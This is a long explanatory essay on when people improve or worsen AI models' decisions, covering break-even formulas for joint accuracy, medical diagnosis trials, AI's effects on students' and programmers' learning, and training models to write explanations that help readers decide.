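The formula for joint accuracy, *pA* + (1 − *p*)*R*, can show when people add to a model and when they take away from it. The model alone is right in a share *p* of cases, so people do better than the model if

*pA + (1 − p)R > p*

Subtracting *pA* from both sides gives

*(1 − p)R > p(1 − A)*

On the left are the wrong answers that people correct, and on the right are the right answers that they throw away. Solving for *p* gives the break-even point, the accuracy above which people make the model's results worse:

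*p < R ÷ (R + 1 − A)*

When people answered law-school questions with an LLM's explanations, their agreement rate *A* was 0.892 and their error recovery *R* was 0.475. The break-even point is therefore 0.475 ÷ 0.583, or about 81%. The model's accuracy was well below that, at 60%. The table shows what would happen per 100 cases, rounded, with better models if people kept accepting and correcting answers at the same rates.

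| Model alone is right | Wrong answers people correct | Right answers people reject | People with the model are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19.0 | 6.5 | 72.5 |
| 75 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 78.8 |
| 90 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 85.0 |
| 95 | 2.4 | 10.3 | 87.1 |

People get more right as the model improves, but once the model's accuracy passes 81%, they fall increasingly behind it. A company that measured only its staff's accuracy would see steady progress and might not notice that the model alone would be more accurate.

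If people reject even a few of a very accurate model's right answers, they can lose more accuracy than they gain by correcting its errors. If the model is right 95% of the time and people reject 1% of its right answers, they have to correct 19% of its errors to be as accurate as the model alone. If it is right 99% of the time and they reject the same share, they have to correct 99% of its errors.

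All this assumes that *A* and *R* stay fixed as the model improves, but they might change for several reasons. People who learn that a model is nearly always right will probably accept more of its answers. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and people accept 98% of its right answers but correct only 20% of its wrong ones. They then get 90.2% right, slightly more than the model alone, instead of the 85% in the table.

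A better model may also make different kinds of mistakes. Improvement may remove the obvious mistakes first and leave the ones that people find hardest to notice, which would lower *R*. But if the remaining mistakes happen mostly because nobody told the model certain facts, a person who knows those facts could catch them easily, and *R* would rise.

The rates also depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiments on law-school questions and visual puzzles. By the same calculation, the break-even point for puzzles was only 51% with an LLM's explanations and 61% with probabilities. The AI's accuracy was 60% on both tasks, so the experiments don't show how the same people would behave with a better model. The participants were science and engineering students, who may be better or worse than other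 people at catching a faulty argument.

Complementarity also requires a person and a model together to beat the person alone. No group answered the law questions without AI, so the students who beat the model might have done just as well alone.

### When people and models make the same mistakes

People can correct more of a model's errors when they would not have made the same ones themselves. Suppose a person working alone would get 70 of 100 questions right and a model would get 80. If they never failed on the same question, at least one of them would be right every time. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on about six questions, so someone who always knew which of them to believe could get 94 right. But if the person also failed on 18 of the 20 questions the model got wrong, nobody could get more than 82 right by choosing between their answers.

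Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse a person who has to use an AI's forecasts without knowing how good they are. The person wants a rule for using them that can never be worse on average than ignoring them, and is sometimes better. If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated, or tend to go in opposite directions, such a rule exists as long as the AI's forecasts have some minimum connection with the truth. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, it exists only when

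*shared error < AI's minimum signal × share of error in the person's forecasts*

The shared error is an upper bound on the covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, where covariance measures how two quantities vary together. The AI's minimum signal is a lower bound on the covariance between its forecasts and the truth. The last term is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error.

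If the minimum signal is 0.5, someone whose forecasts are 40% error can benefit as long as the shared error is below 0.2. For a better forecaster with 10% error, the shared error has to be below 0.05. So when people and AI make similar mistakes, mainly poor forecasters can safely use the AI. Byun and Wilder interpret this as a move towards automation, because the AI is making up for the person's weakness.

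In a comparison of forecasts of real events and social science study results, people and LLMs tended to err in the same direction. Telling the LLM to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced this overlap but did not consistently remove it.

A worst-case guarantee is a strong requirement, and this one only concerns augmentation, meaning whether people do better with the AI than they would alone. People who know how good the AI is don't need the guarantee. In Byun and Wilder's model, they can benefit whenever its forecasts contain any information about the truth that they don't already have. Feedback is one way to find out how good the AI is, so this is another reason to expect feedback to help.

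### Doctors with models and models without doctors

Medicine has some of the best evidence, because many cases have an established diagnosis and doctors are skilled enough to add something. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians did hardly any better with GPT-4 than without it, and GPT-4 alone did much better than either group. But the trial took place in late 2023, and its evidence about the model alone is thin. The researchers ran GPT-4 alone three times on six cases, and the uncertainty range for its lead over the doctors working without it is 2 to 30 percentage points. These limits weaken the trial as evidence that doctors waste a model's abilities, which is how people often cite it.

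The model also had some advantages. The researchers had refined its prompt in advance, whereas 14 of the 50 doctors had used such a model once or never. Scores depended partly on listing the findings for and against each diagnosis, which a model can do in seconds, while the doctors had an hour for up to six cases.

The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) reports the results of later trials. In one, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care. They scored 35.7% without GPT-4 and 43.0% with it, almost the same as GPT-4 alone (43.7%). *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* adds that the doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case. In another trial, physicians listed up to ten possible diagnoses. Their lists included the right one 44.4% of the time without a model from Google and 51.7% with it, while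 the lists from the model alone included it 59.1% of the time.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, the gap between the assisted doctors and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance. (The paper gives the AI's own score as 90% in one place and 87% in another.) Some doctors made their own assessment first and pasted it in along with the case. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts showed signs that it hadn't. A model that starts from the doctor's answer can repeat the doctor's mistakes and is less likely to correct them.

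Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who gave theirs first. In an analysis of 52 clinical studies (abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*), clinicians similarly gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. Less experienced clinicians also gained more than senior ones. The AI often improved clinicians' performance, but the two together rarely beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

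Few studies so far have looked at LLMs in particular. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for peer-reviewed comparisons up to June 2025 and found ten. Only two could be combined to estimate diagnostic accuracy. In those, clinicians with an LLM were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one, but the uncertainty range, 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether the LLM helped or hurt. In two studies with broader scores for diagnosis and treatment, scores improved by 4.9 percentage points, but a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not always do better than the model.

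Evidence about models alone is growing faster than evidence about people using them. Of the eight studies in the supplement that compare doctors with AI, only three also tested doctors using the AI, and all three used older models. None of the four studies from 2026 tested doctors using the AI.

Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science* has the same gap. It tested MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents play a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

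Sizov (2026), in a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, notes that the doctors worked individually and that much of the improvement came from the underlying models, the best of which were GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The study is strong evidence that the system is better than a general physician at this kind of case. But the doctors did not use the system, so the study can't show whether a doctor would improve or worsen the system's diagnoses.

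The system was wrong in 17 of every 100 hard cases. If the doctors' errors were unrelated to the system's, they would be right in 36% of those cases, or about six. By this rough estimate, they could raise accuracy from 83% to only about 89%, even if they always knew whom to believe. They could add even less if they failed on the same cases as the system, as people and LLMs tend to do in forecasting. They would also have to be very careful about overruling it, because for every 1% of its right diagnoses that they rejected, they would need to correct nearly 5% of its wrong ones to break even.

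Other doctors might add more. Park (2026), writing for the South Korean site iNews24, reports the news site TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, and none took part in the study. Better knowledge would not be enough, though, if specialists overruled the system as often as the kidney specialists overruled GPT-5. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study therefore did not establish whether patients would be better off. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

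### The case for letting the model decide

If a model is clearly better than people at a task, a person who checks its answers may do more harm than good. A doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis harms the patient just as a wrong diagnosis from the model would. At the rates from the law questions, a model that is right 95% of the time would make five mistakes in 100 cases on its own, and about 13 if a person made the final decision. Those roughly eight extra mistakes are hard to justify to the people they affect, particularly when checking also takes time the doctor could have spent with another patient.

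Medical Economics presented this argument to doctors in August 2026, based partly on the review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Expertise may not solve the problem. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 75% of studies on advice from algorithms found that people were averse to it, and the aversion was strongest among highly expert decision-makers.

The argument is convincing for tasks where the model has all the relevant facts, the right answer is clear and a fair test has shown that people lower its accuracy. It is less convincing as a general rule about doctors. The review includes only experiments from before July 2023, and in more than 95% of its systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Other ways of working together might do better. Higher accuracy on test cases also may not make patients healthier. In the Nairobi trial, an AI tool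 improved treatment plans without significantly changing how often treatment failed.

### The case for keeping people in charge

In most of these experiments, the person and the model saw the same prepared case, so the person could contribute only judgement. In practice, a doctor can also examine the patient, and may know that the patient stopped taking the last three drugs because of side effects. Having information the model lacks can determine whether people raise or lower its accuracy. In the example of the 100 tenants, the model was right in 90 cases when it had every fact and in 75 when it had only what the tenants wrote. At the rates in the table above, people would lower its accuracy by five percentage points in the first situation and raise it by almost four in the second.

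The doctor could tell the model about the side effects and let it decide again, but this works only if the doctor thinks to mention them and can put them into words. Doctors may notice that a patient looks much sicker than the test results suggest without being able to say why. The paper on the GPT-4 trial warned against using LLMs for diagnosis without a physician, because clinicians had already collected and summarised the information in the test cases.

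A model also can't decide what a person should want. It may estimate the average value of going to court, £390, more accurately than the tenant can, but the tenant may still need £300 this week. So the model can estimate what would happen, and the tenant can choose which risk to take. The same goes for a patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one.

Accountability is a separate reason to keep doctors involved. The American College of Physicians, quoted in Medical Economics, holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" doctors' decision-making. If a treatment goes wrong, the patient can ask a doctor to justify it, and a court can hold the doctor responsible. Accountability is important, but it doesn't require a doctor to review every case, and a doctor who approves 300 recommendations a day can't really answer for each of them. A hospital or a company could accept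 responsibility for a model's decisions, as manufacturers already do for other products.

Rare errors may be the strongest reason to have people check a model's answers, because the break-even condition treats every mistake as equally bad. If a model is right 95% of the time, the people in the table correct 2.4 wrong answers and reject 10.3 right ones. Their checking is still worthwhile if each correction prevents more than about 4.3 times as much harm as each wrong rejection causes. That is plausible if the model occasionally recommends a dangerous dose and the doctor's alternative is usually a slightly less effective drug, but much less plausible if the doctor sometimes rejects a correct cancer diagnosis.

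Dangerous advice may not be rare. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a test of 31 LLMs on 100 real consultations, in which recommendations had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Having a person check the advice protects patients only if that person catches the dangerous errors, such as a fatal dose, and not just the harmless ones.

### Dividing the cases

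A hospital could let the model decide the cases in which it is most likely to be right and leave the others to a doctor. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes research on 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI system outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research, proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and giving the rest to doctors, who would see the AI's output only when they were unsure.

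Cohen and colleagues calculated what would happen if the AI decided the easy visual puzzles by itself, and their result suggests how much a rule like this could gain. The agreement rate rose from 75.8% to 95.0%, while error recovery fell only from 37.5% to 31.2%. By the formula above, that raises the break-even point from about 61% to 86%. People could therefore still improve on a much better model if they handled only the doubtful cases, assuming they did as well on those as when they handled every case.

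The rule depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. On the law-school questions, the LLM often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. A person would most need to catch these errors but would never see them under this rule.

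## Whether people still do better without the model

When doctors make more correct diagnoses with a model's help, they may have gained knowledge they can use again, or the model may be supplying answers they still couldn't find themselves. A hospital can tell which only by checking how much of the improvement remains when the doctors work without the model, which is called retained learning.

In a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI, students averaged 96% on a midterm exam they took at home. The professor then held the final exam in person, under supervision, and the average fell to 49%. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, adds that many students dropped the course rather than take it. The final may have been harder than the midterm, though, and nobody knows how the same students would have done if they had never used AI. To measure what a model does to learning,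 researchers need a comparison group:

*effect on retained learning = unaided score after learning with the model − unaided score after learning without it*

Both groups take the same test without the model, as in the experiment where Ai and colleagues taught people a strategy for finding faults in circuits. The timing of the test matters too, because people who do well an hour after a lesson may have forgotten most of it a month later.

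An invented example shows how practice scores can rise while test scores fall. Students have 20 practice problems. They would score 30% on a test beforehand, and they gain two percentage points for each problem they work through themselves, right or wrong. They correctly solve half of the problems they work through. Some students have a model that gives answers, and they copy 12 correct answers from it. Others have a model that explains their mistakes after each attempt, which raises the gain to 2.5 points per problem.

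| | Problems worked through | Answers copied | Practice score | Test score without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20 | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| Model gives answers | 8 | 12 | 80% | 46% |
| Model explains mistakes | 20 | 0 | 50% | 80% |

A school that looked only at practice scores would choose the model that gives answers, and its students would learn the least.

### Mathematics in Turkey and physics at Harvard

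*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute sessions, the students revised mathematics that their teachers had already covered. They first solved practice problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam with no help. For the practice problems, they were also randomly assigned a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. Teachers had helped to write the tutor's instructions.

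KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to students who had no AI.

| | Practice problems solved correctly | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | About the same |

These are relative differences, not percentage points. If students without AI had averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, those with the plain chatbot would have averaged about 50.

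Bastani and colleagues think that students used the plain chatbot as a crutch. The tutor version largely prevented the harm, but its students did no better on the exam than students without AI, even though they had solved more than twice as many practice problems. Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor withheld answers and drew on guidance from teachers, and the experiment can't show which of these protected the students. Because each exam came straight after the practice, the lower scores mean that students with the plain chatbot learned less, not that they forgot more.

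Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, got a much better result with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student studied surface tension one week and fluid flow the next, one with an AI tutor and the other in class. Students learned more with the tutor, and in less time.

The class was a demanding comparison. Students worked on problems together while the lecturer gave feedback, and explanations came after they had struggled a bit. Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, told Harvard (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught". According to KQED, Kestin tried to reproduce this method in the tutor, which used the same activities and the feedback notes he had prepared for the class. The tutor was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

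The tutor in Turkey also withheld answers, so hints alone can't explain why only the Harvard tutor raised learning. A more likely reason is what the AI replaced. At Harvard it replaced a lesson that introduced new material, and a tutor can let each student go at their own pace and ask about whatever they don't understand, which a lecturer with a full room can't do. The Turkish students had already heard their teachers' explanations and needed practice, which the AI could easily do for them. The students also differed in age and probably in motivation, and no experiment has separated these possible causes. Kestin and colleagues recommend using a tutor to introduce a subject outside class, so that teachers can spend lessons on harder work.

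### AI that explains and AI that does the work

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a review of the wider evidence in November 2026. Of the 1,686 papers on AI in education they collected, only 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect. They conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, though neither use has consistent results. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, likewise reports that some uses look more promising than others and that almost all have caveats.

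Some of the clearest evidence about AI that produces work comes from a trial by Barcaui, in which 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, and those with traditional resources spent 5.8. On a surprise test 45 days later, the students who had worked without ChatGPT understood the subject better. Their extra study time may fully explain the difference, but ChatGPT presumably allowed the others to stop early.

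Rismanchian and colleagues found signs of the same thing in everyday use. They analysed 3.2 million interactions with an American mathematics program, comparing problems that students could easily type into a chatbot with problems about graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the easy-to-type problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of getting those problems right fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. For a student who would otherwise have had an 80% chance (odds of four to one), that means a drop to 75% (three to one). This was not a randomised trial, but any other cause of the drop would have to have affected easy-to-type problems more than graph problems.

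Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. Those with AI knew more about the topic immediately afterward and a week later. Students who used the AI mainly to draft their essays wrote better ones with its help, but this advantage disappeared when they later wrote one alone. Gains persisted more among students who used the AI for explanations. The students chose how to use it, however, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in the topic.

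Other experiments don't fit the distinction so well. Cao and colleagues gave 199 college students feedback from GPT-5 on their answers. Students who immediately saw the right answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. In a trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues with almost 7,000 American pupils, an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations did not improve overall results on a later test. It slowed practice down, so pupils got through fewer questions. An explanation can therefore also reduce how much students practise if it takes up time they would have spent on the next problem.

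Trying a problem before seeing the answer, as Cao's students did, does not always help, so it does not fully reconcile these results. Singh and colleagues found no significant difference in later test scores between graduate students who had to make their own attempt before the AI helped and those who could ask for help at once. Fischer and colleagues had 334 students in Germany study an economics text for 25 minutes. Those who could use an AI tutor from the start did better on an unaided test than those who had to wait ten minutes for it, and both groups did better than students with no tutor.

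Students also can't be relied on to choose the method that teaches them most. Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 study two texts by taking notes, by using a chatbot, or by doing both. The pupils found the chatbot more helpful and preferred it, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least.

Deming is more optimistic than Walker and colleagues about AI in education. Deming read 75 studies, of which 49 had broadly positive results, 16 had mixed results or no effect, and 10 had negative results. This count could mislead if researchers tend not to publish disappointing results. Deming thinks this isn't a serious problem, because 9 of the 14 studies that were definitely preregistered were positive, which is about the same proportion. But 14 studies are too few to show that the proportions match. Researchers can also preregister a study and never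 publish its results, and Deming could not have counted such studies.

Summaries of the research deserve particular caution. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that each combine the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 reached a positive conclusion, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

In one of the most encouraging trials, teachers in Sierra Leone used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Among 1,423 pupils, scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 60% of the comparison group. The pupils worked in pairs towards goals set by the teacher and discussed the work as a class, so the gain may be due as much to how the lessons were run as to the AI. Pupils who were already good at mathematics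 gained more.

Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether such gains last. The follow-up tests in which students retained what they had learned with AI took place three days to a week later.

### Learning from the AI and learning about it

Adults who use a model at work can get better results over time without improving at the task, because they may only be learning when to trust the model. *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) distinguishes learning from the AI, which means making better decisions alone, from learning about the AI, which means giving its advice the right weight.

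Suppose a house is worth $335,000. A buyer guesses $300,000, an AI system estimates $340,000, and the buyer moves a quarter of the way towards the AI's estimate. The table shows what happens if the buyer then learns in either way and sees a similar house.

| | Guess alone | Weight on the AI | Final estimate | Error with the AI | Error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | $300,000 | 25% | $310,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
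| Learned about the AI | $300,000 | 75% | $330,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Learned from the AI | $320,000 | 25% | $325,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |

The buyer who learned about the AI makes the best estimate with its help, but without it does no better than before. Only the buyer who learned from the AI has retained anything about house prices.

Jiang and colleagues had 288 people predict house prices with the help of machine learning models (not LLMs). Some models showed the rules behind their predictions, and others ("black boxes") gave only the prediction. People learned most from models that showed their rules, especially when the rules used few factors. They learned more about the AI from black boxes and from models with more complex rules, because these models made people less inclined to dismiss good advice.

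The best model to work with therefore depended on the person. People who were poor at the task did best with visible rules of moderate complexity, from which they could learn something without dismissing too much good advice. People who were already good at it did best with a black box, since they had less to learn and were more inclined to dismiss advice. A company that wants its staff to improve might choose a different model from a company that only wants accurate estimates this year. The benefit of the black box also depends on its advice being good, because people who stop dismissing bad advice will do worse. Telling people how accurate their estimates turned out to be could reduce that risk.

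### Programmers and a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when an LLM helps them with unfamiliar work. They recruited 52 people who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short pieces of code, one of them a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

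The programmers who'd had AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those without it (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.010). The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

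The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that solving these errors taught people how Trio works. Losing the ability to find mistakes would be worrying, because people need it to check code an AI has written.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI into six groups by how they used it.

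| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

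The people who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything over, and scored far higher. This is weak evidence that asking for explanations protects learning, because the groups are tiny and the 86% comes from two people. The programmers also chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with. Programmers who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it in, so the extra physical effort didn't seem to help.

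The main comparison is stronger, because the programmers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Those without it may still, by chance, have known a little more at the start. Six of them got full marks on an earlier test of related ideas, compared with three of those with AI. Adjusting for how fast people completed an easy warm-up task hardly changed the result, but that speed doesn't directly measure knowledge of those ideas.

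The conditions also encouraged people to let the AI do the work. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, so the programmers had little reason to learn a library they might never use again. Someone who needed Trio for a new job might ask more questions. But newer tools that write and test code by themselves leave the programmer with even less to do. People took the quiz straight after the work, so it measured what they had learned within about an hour, not what they would have known months later.

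Getting people to work without AI was difficult. In the first trial run, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. The researchers switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Studies without such checks may underestimate how much AI affects learning, because some people in their comparison groups are using it too.

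### If the model is always at hand

Losing a skill may not matter if a model can always supply it. Few people mind that they can't work out a square root by hand, and a tenant with a single dispute has little reason to study housing law. Barcaui's students saved 2.6 hours, which would be worthwhile if only the presentation mattered. According to Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026), delegating mental work can give students more room to explore ideas, but it can also let them skip the struggle that helps them learn.

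How much losing skill lowers people's accuracy depends partly on how often the model is wrong. Suppose people accept 98% of the right answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. By the formula for joint accuracy, they get 92.2% of decisions right if they can correct 40% of its errors and 90.2% if they can correct only 20%, a drop of two percentage points. With a model that is right 60% of the time, the same decline in skill would reduce their accuracy by eight points. So as models improve, people need their own skill less often to catch errors.

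People also need the skill when the model is unavailable. If the model is unavailable for one decision in 20, and people alone get 70% right with the skill and 50% without it, lacking the skill lowers their overall accuracy by another percentage point. Together with the uncorrected errors, that makes about three extra mistakes per 100 decisions with the better model. Whether training is worthwhile depends on how serious those mistakes are. A hospital would be right to train its doctors to avoid three wrong doses, but few people would study for months to avoid three badly written letters.

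This calculation probably understates the value of knowledge, because it assumes that the model is equally accurate for everyone. Someone who understands a subject can give the model better information, as the law students did when they described a case, and knows better what to ask. To find out how much this matters, researchers could teach one group a subject without AI, let another group rely on AI from the start, and then test everyone with the model available. If the group taught without AI still did better, constant access to a model would not make up for what the others had missed. Bastani and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin, tested people only without AI, so their results can't settle the question.

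People also don't always want just the answer. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement, reproduced in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that LLMs can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

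They argue that the solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because nobody could have found it without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying these ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. If AI companies announce solutions faster than anyone can write them up properly, mathematics may gain many true statements without the understanding that used to come with them.

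The medallists make a similar point about education. Mathematicians often give students problems mainly to develop their skills. The professor may already know the answer, so getting it from a model helps neither the professor nor the student, even if the model will always be available.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expects the medallists' objections to look weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully understand. Nguyen thinks many mathematicians working together may be able to interpret what an AI system produces, as they already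 do with human work.

That is a good answer to the worry that nobody will understand the new proofs, and the medallists themselves say AI could speed up genuine study. But it is a weaker answer to the worry about students, because mathematicians can share the work of interpreting a proof only if enough of them have learned to follow one. The experiments in Turkey and with Trio suggest that people learn less when they let an AI do the exercises.

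## Training models to explain for better decisions

Developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses, each response gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. One common score depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a confusing explanation doesn't lower it. Another depends on which of two responses a person or another model picks as better. This rewards explanations that readers like, which aren't always the ones that help them. Neither score depends on what readers do after reading the explanation.

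### Scoring the reader's decision

An explanation could instead earn a score for the decisions people make after reading it. Because people react differently to the same text, the score has to be an average:

*value of an explanation = sum, over the possible decisions, of (share of readers who make that decision × what the decision is worth)*

For the tenant whose landlord offered £300, going to court was worth £390 on average. If 80% of tenants in that position go to court after reading an explanation and the rest settle, the explanation is worth 0.8 × £390 + 0.2 × £300 = £372. If only half go to court after reading another explanation, that one is worth £345, even if tenants found it more pleasant to read. When a decision is either right or wrong, an explanation's value is the share of readers who decide correctly.

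An early version of this idea dealt with confidence. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, had a small model write a paragraph about a topic. A simulated reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and the model got a higher reward when the reader gave the right answer a higher probability. The model learned to write phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". When people read its paragraphs, their confidence matched their accuracy better than when they read those of a model trained only to be factually correct, and their answers were at least as accurate. But Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, which people making real decisions don't do.

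*Self-CTRL* (2026) instead rewards explanations that let a reader predict what the model will do. That suits someone who wants to know when a model will refuse a request, but it doesn't reward explanations for improving people's decisions.

### From 21,263 judgments to a simulated reader

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on the decisions of real readers, who judged whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. They collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 summarised each one, then wrote a new post of about the same length from the summary. The researchers told it to sound like a real Reddit user and to avoid giveaways such as bullet points and too many dashes.

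Three leading models then wrote hints for the posts. Each set had two to six lines beginning with "Look for", such as "Look for em dashes", and could not state who had written the post. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers on a public website made 21,263 judgments about whether a human or an AI had written a post. They saw a set of hints beside each post and found out after each judgment whether they were right. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI ones.

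The posts did contain usable clues. Qwen 3.6, an LLM, was right 76.4% of the time when the researchers had it play the participant with posts and hints from the same collection.

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than volunteers can supply. The model in training went through about 1,100 posts three times and wrote eight sets of hints for each post each time, or roughly 27,000 sets in total. Getting four people to judge each set would have taken about 20 months at the website's pace. Shu and colleagues therefore built a simulated reader. Qwen processes the post and the hints, and five small neural networks use its internal activity to predict how likely a person is to answer "AI". On posts it hadn't seen, the simulated reader predicted people's answers correctly 71.0% of the time. A version given only the posts was correct 60.8% of the time, so the hints evidently helped it predict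 how people would answer.

The paper compares the 71.0% with a supposed maximum of 72.9%, which is how often people gave the majority answer for the same post and hints. But each set of hints got only about four answers, and with four answers, about 69% would match the majority even if everyone had tossed a coin. Correcting for this lowers the maximum to about 67%, which is below the simulator's score, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. The final test used real people, so its result doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy.

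During training, the simulator estimated how likely each of the eight sets of hints was to lead a reader to the right answer, and the model became more likely to write hints like the best ones. The reward was based on the logarithm of that probability, so doubling a reader's chance of being right adds about 0.69 to the reward, whether the chance rises from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. If the reward were the plain probability, the second improvement would count four times as much as the first. The logarithm therefore more strongly discourages hints that would mislead nearly everybody. Shu and colleagues did not test whether the plain probability would have worked as well.

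### What the trial found

In the final trial, 693 people made 7,455 judgments about 678 new posts. Each person saw hints from one of four models, all versions of Qwen 3.6 that differed only in their training. The percentages below are estimates adjusted for differences between posts and between people.

| What the training rewarded | People | Right overall | Right on human posts | Right on AI posts |
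|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions by the simulated reader | 230 | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| The same, but with a simulator based on an LLM's judgments | 136 | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Right answers by the model itself | 119 | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Hints that an LLM judge preferred | 208 | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The lead of 8.6 percentage points over the best alternative is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). That alternative used the same method, except that an LLM made the 21,263 judgments instead of people, so the human judgments seem to account for the lead. An LLM can often tell who wrote a post without much help, so its judgments reveal little about which hints would help someone who can't.

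The model that was rewarded for its own correct answers was right 85.7% of the time in a test. But its training did little to help people who read its hints, who were right only 54.6% of the time.

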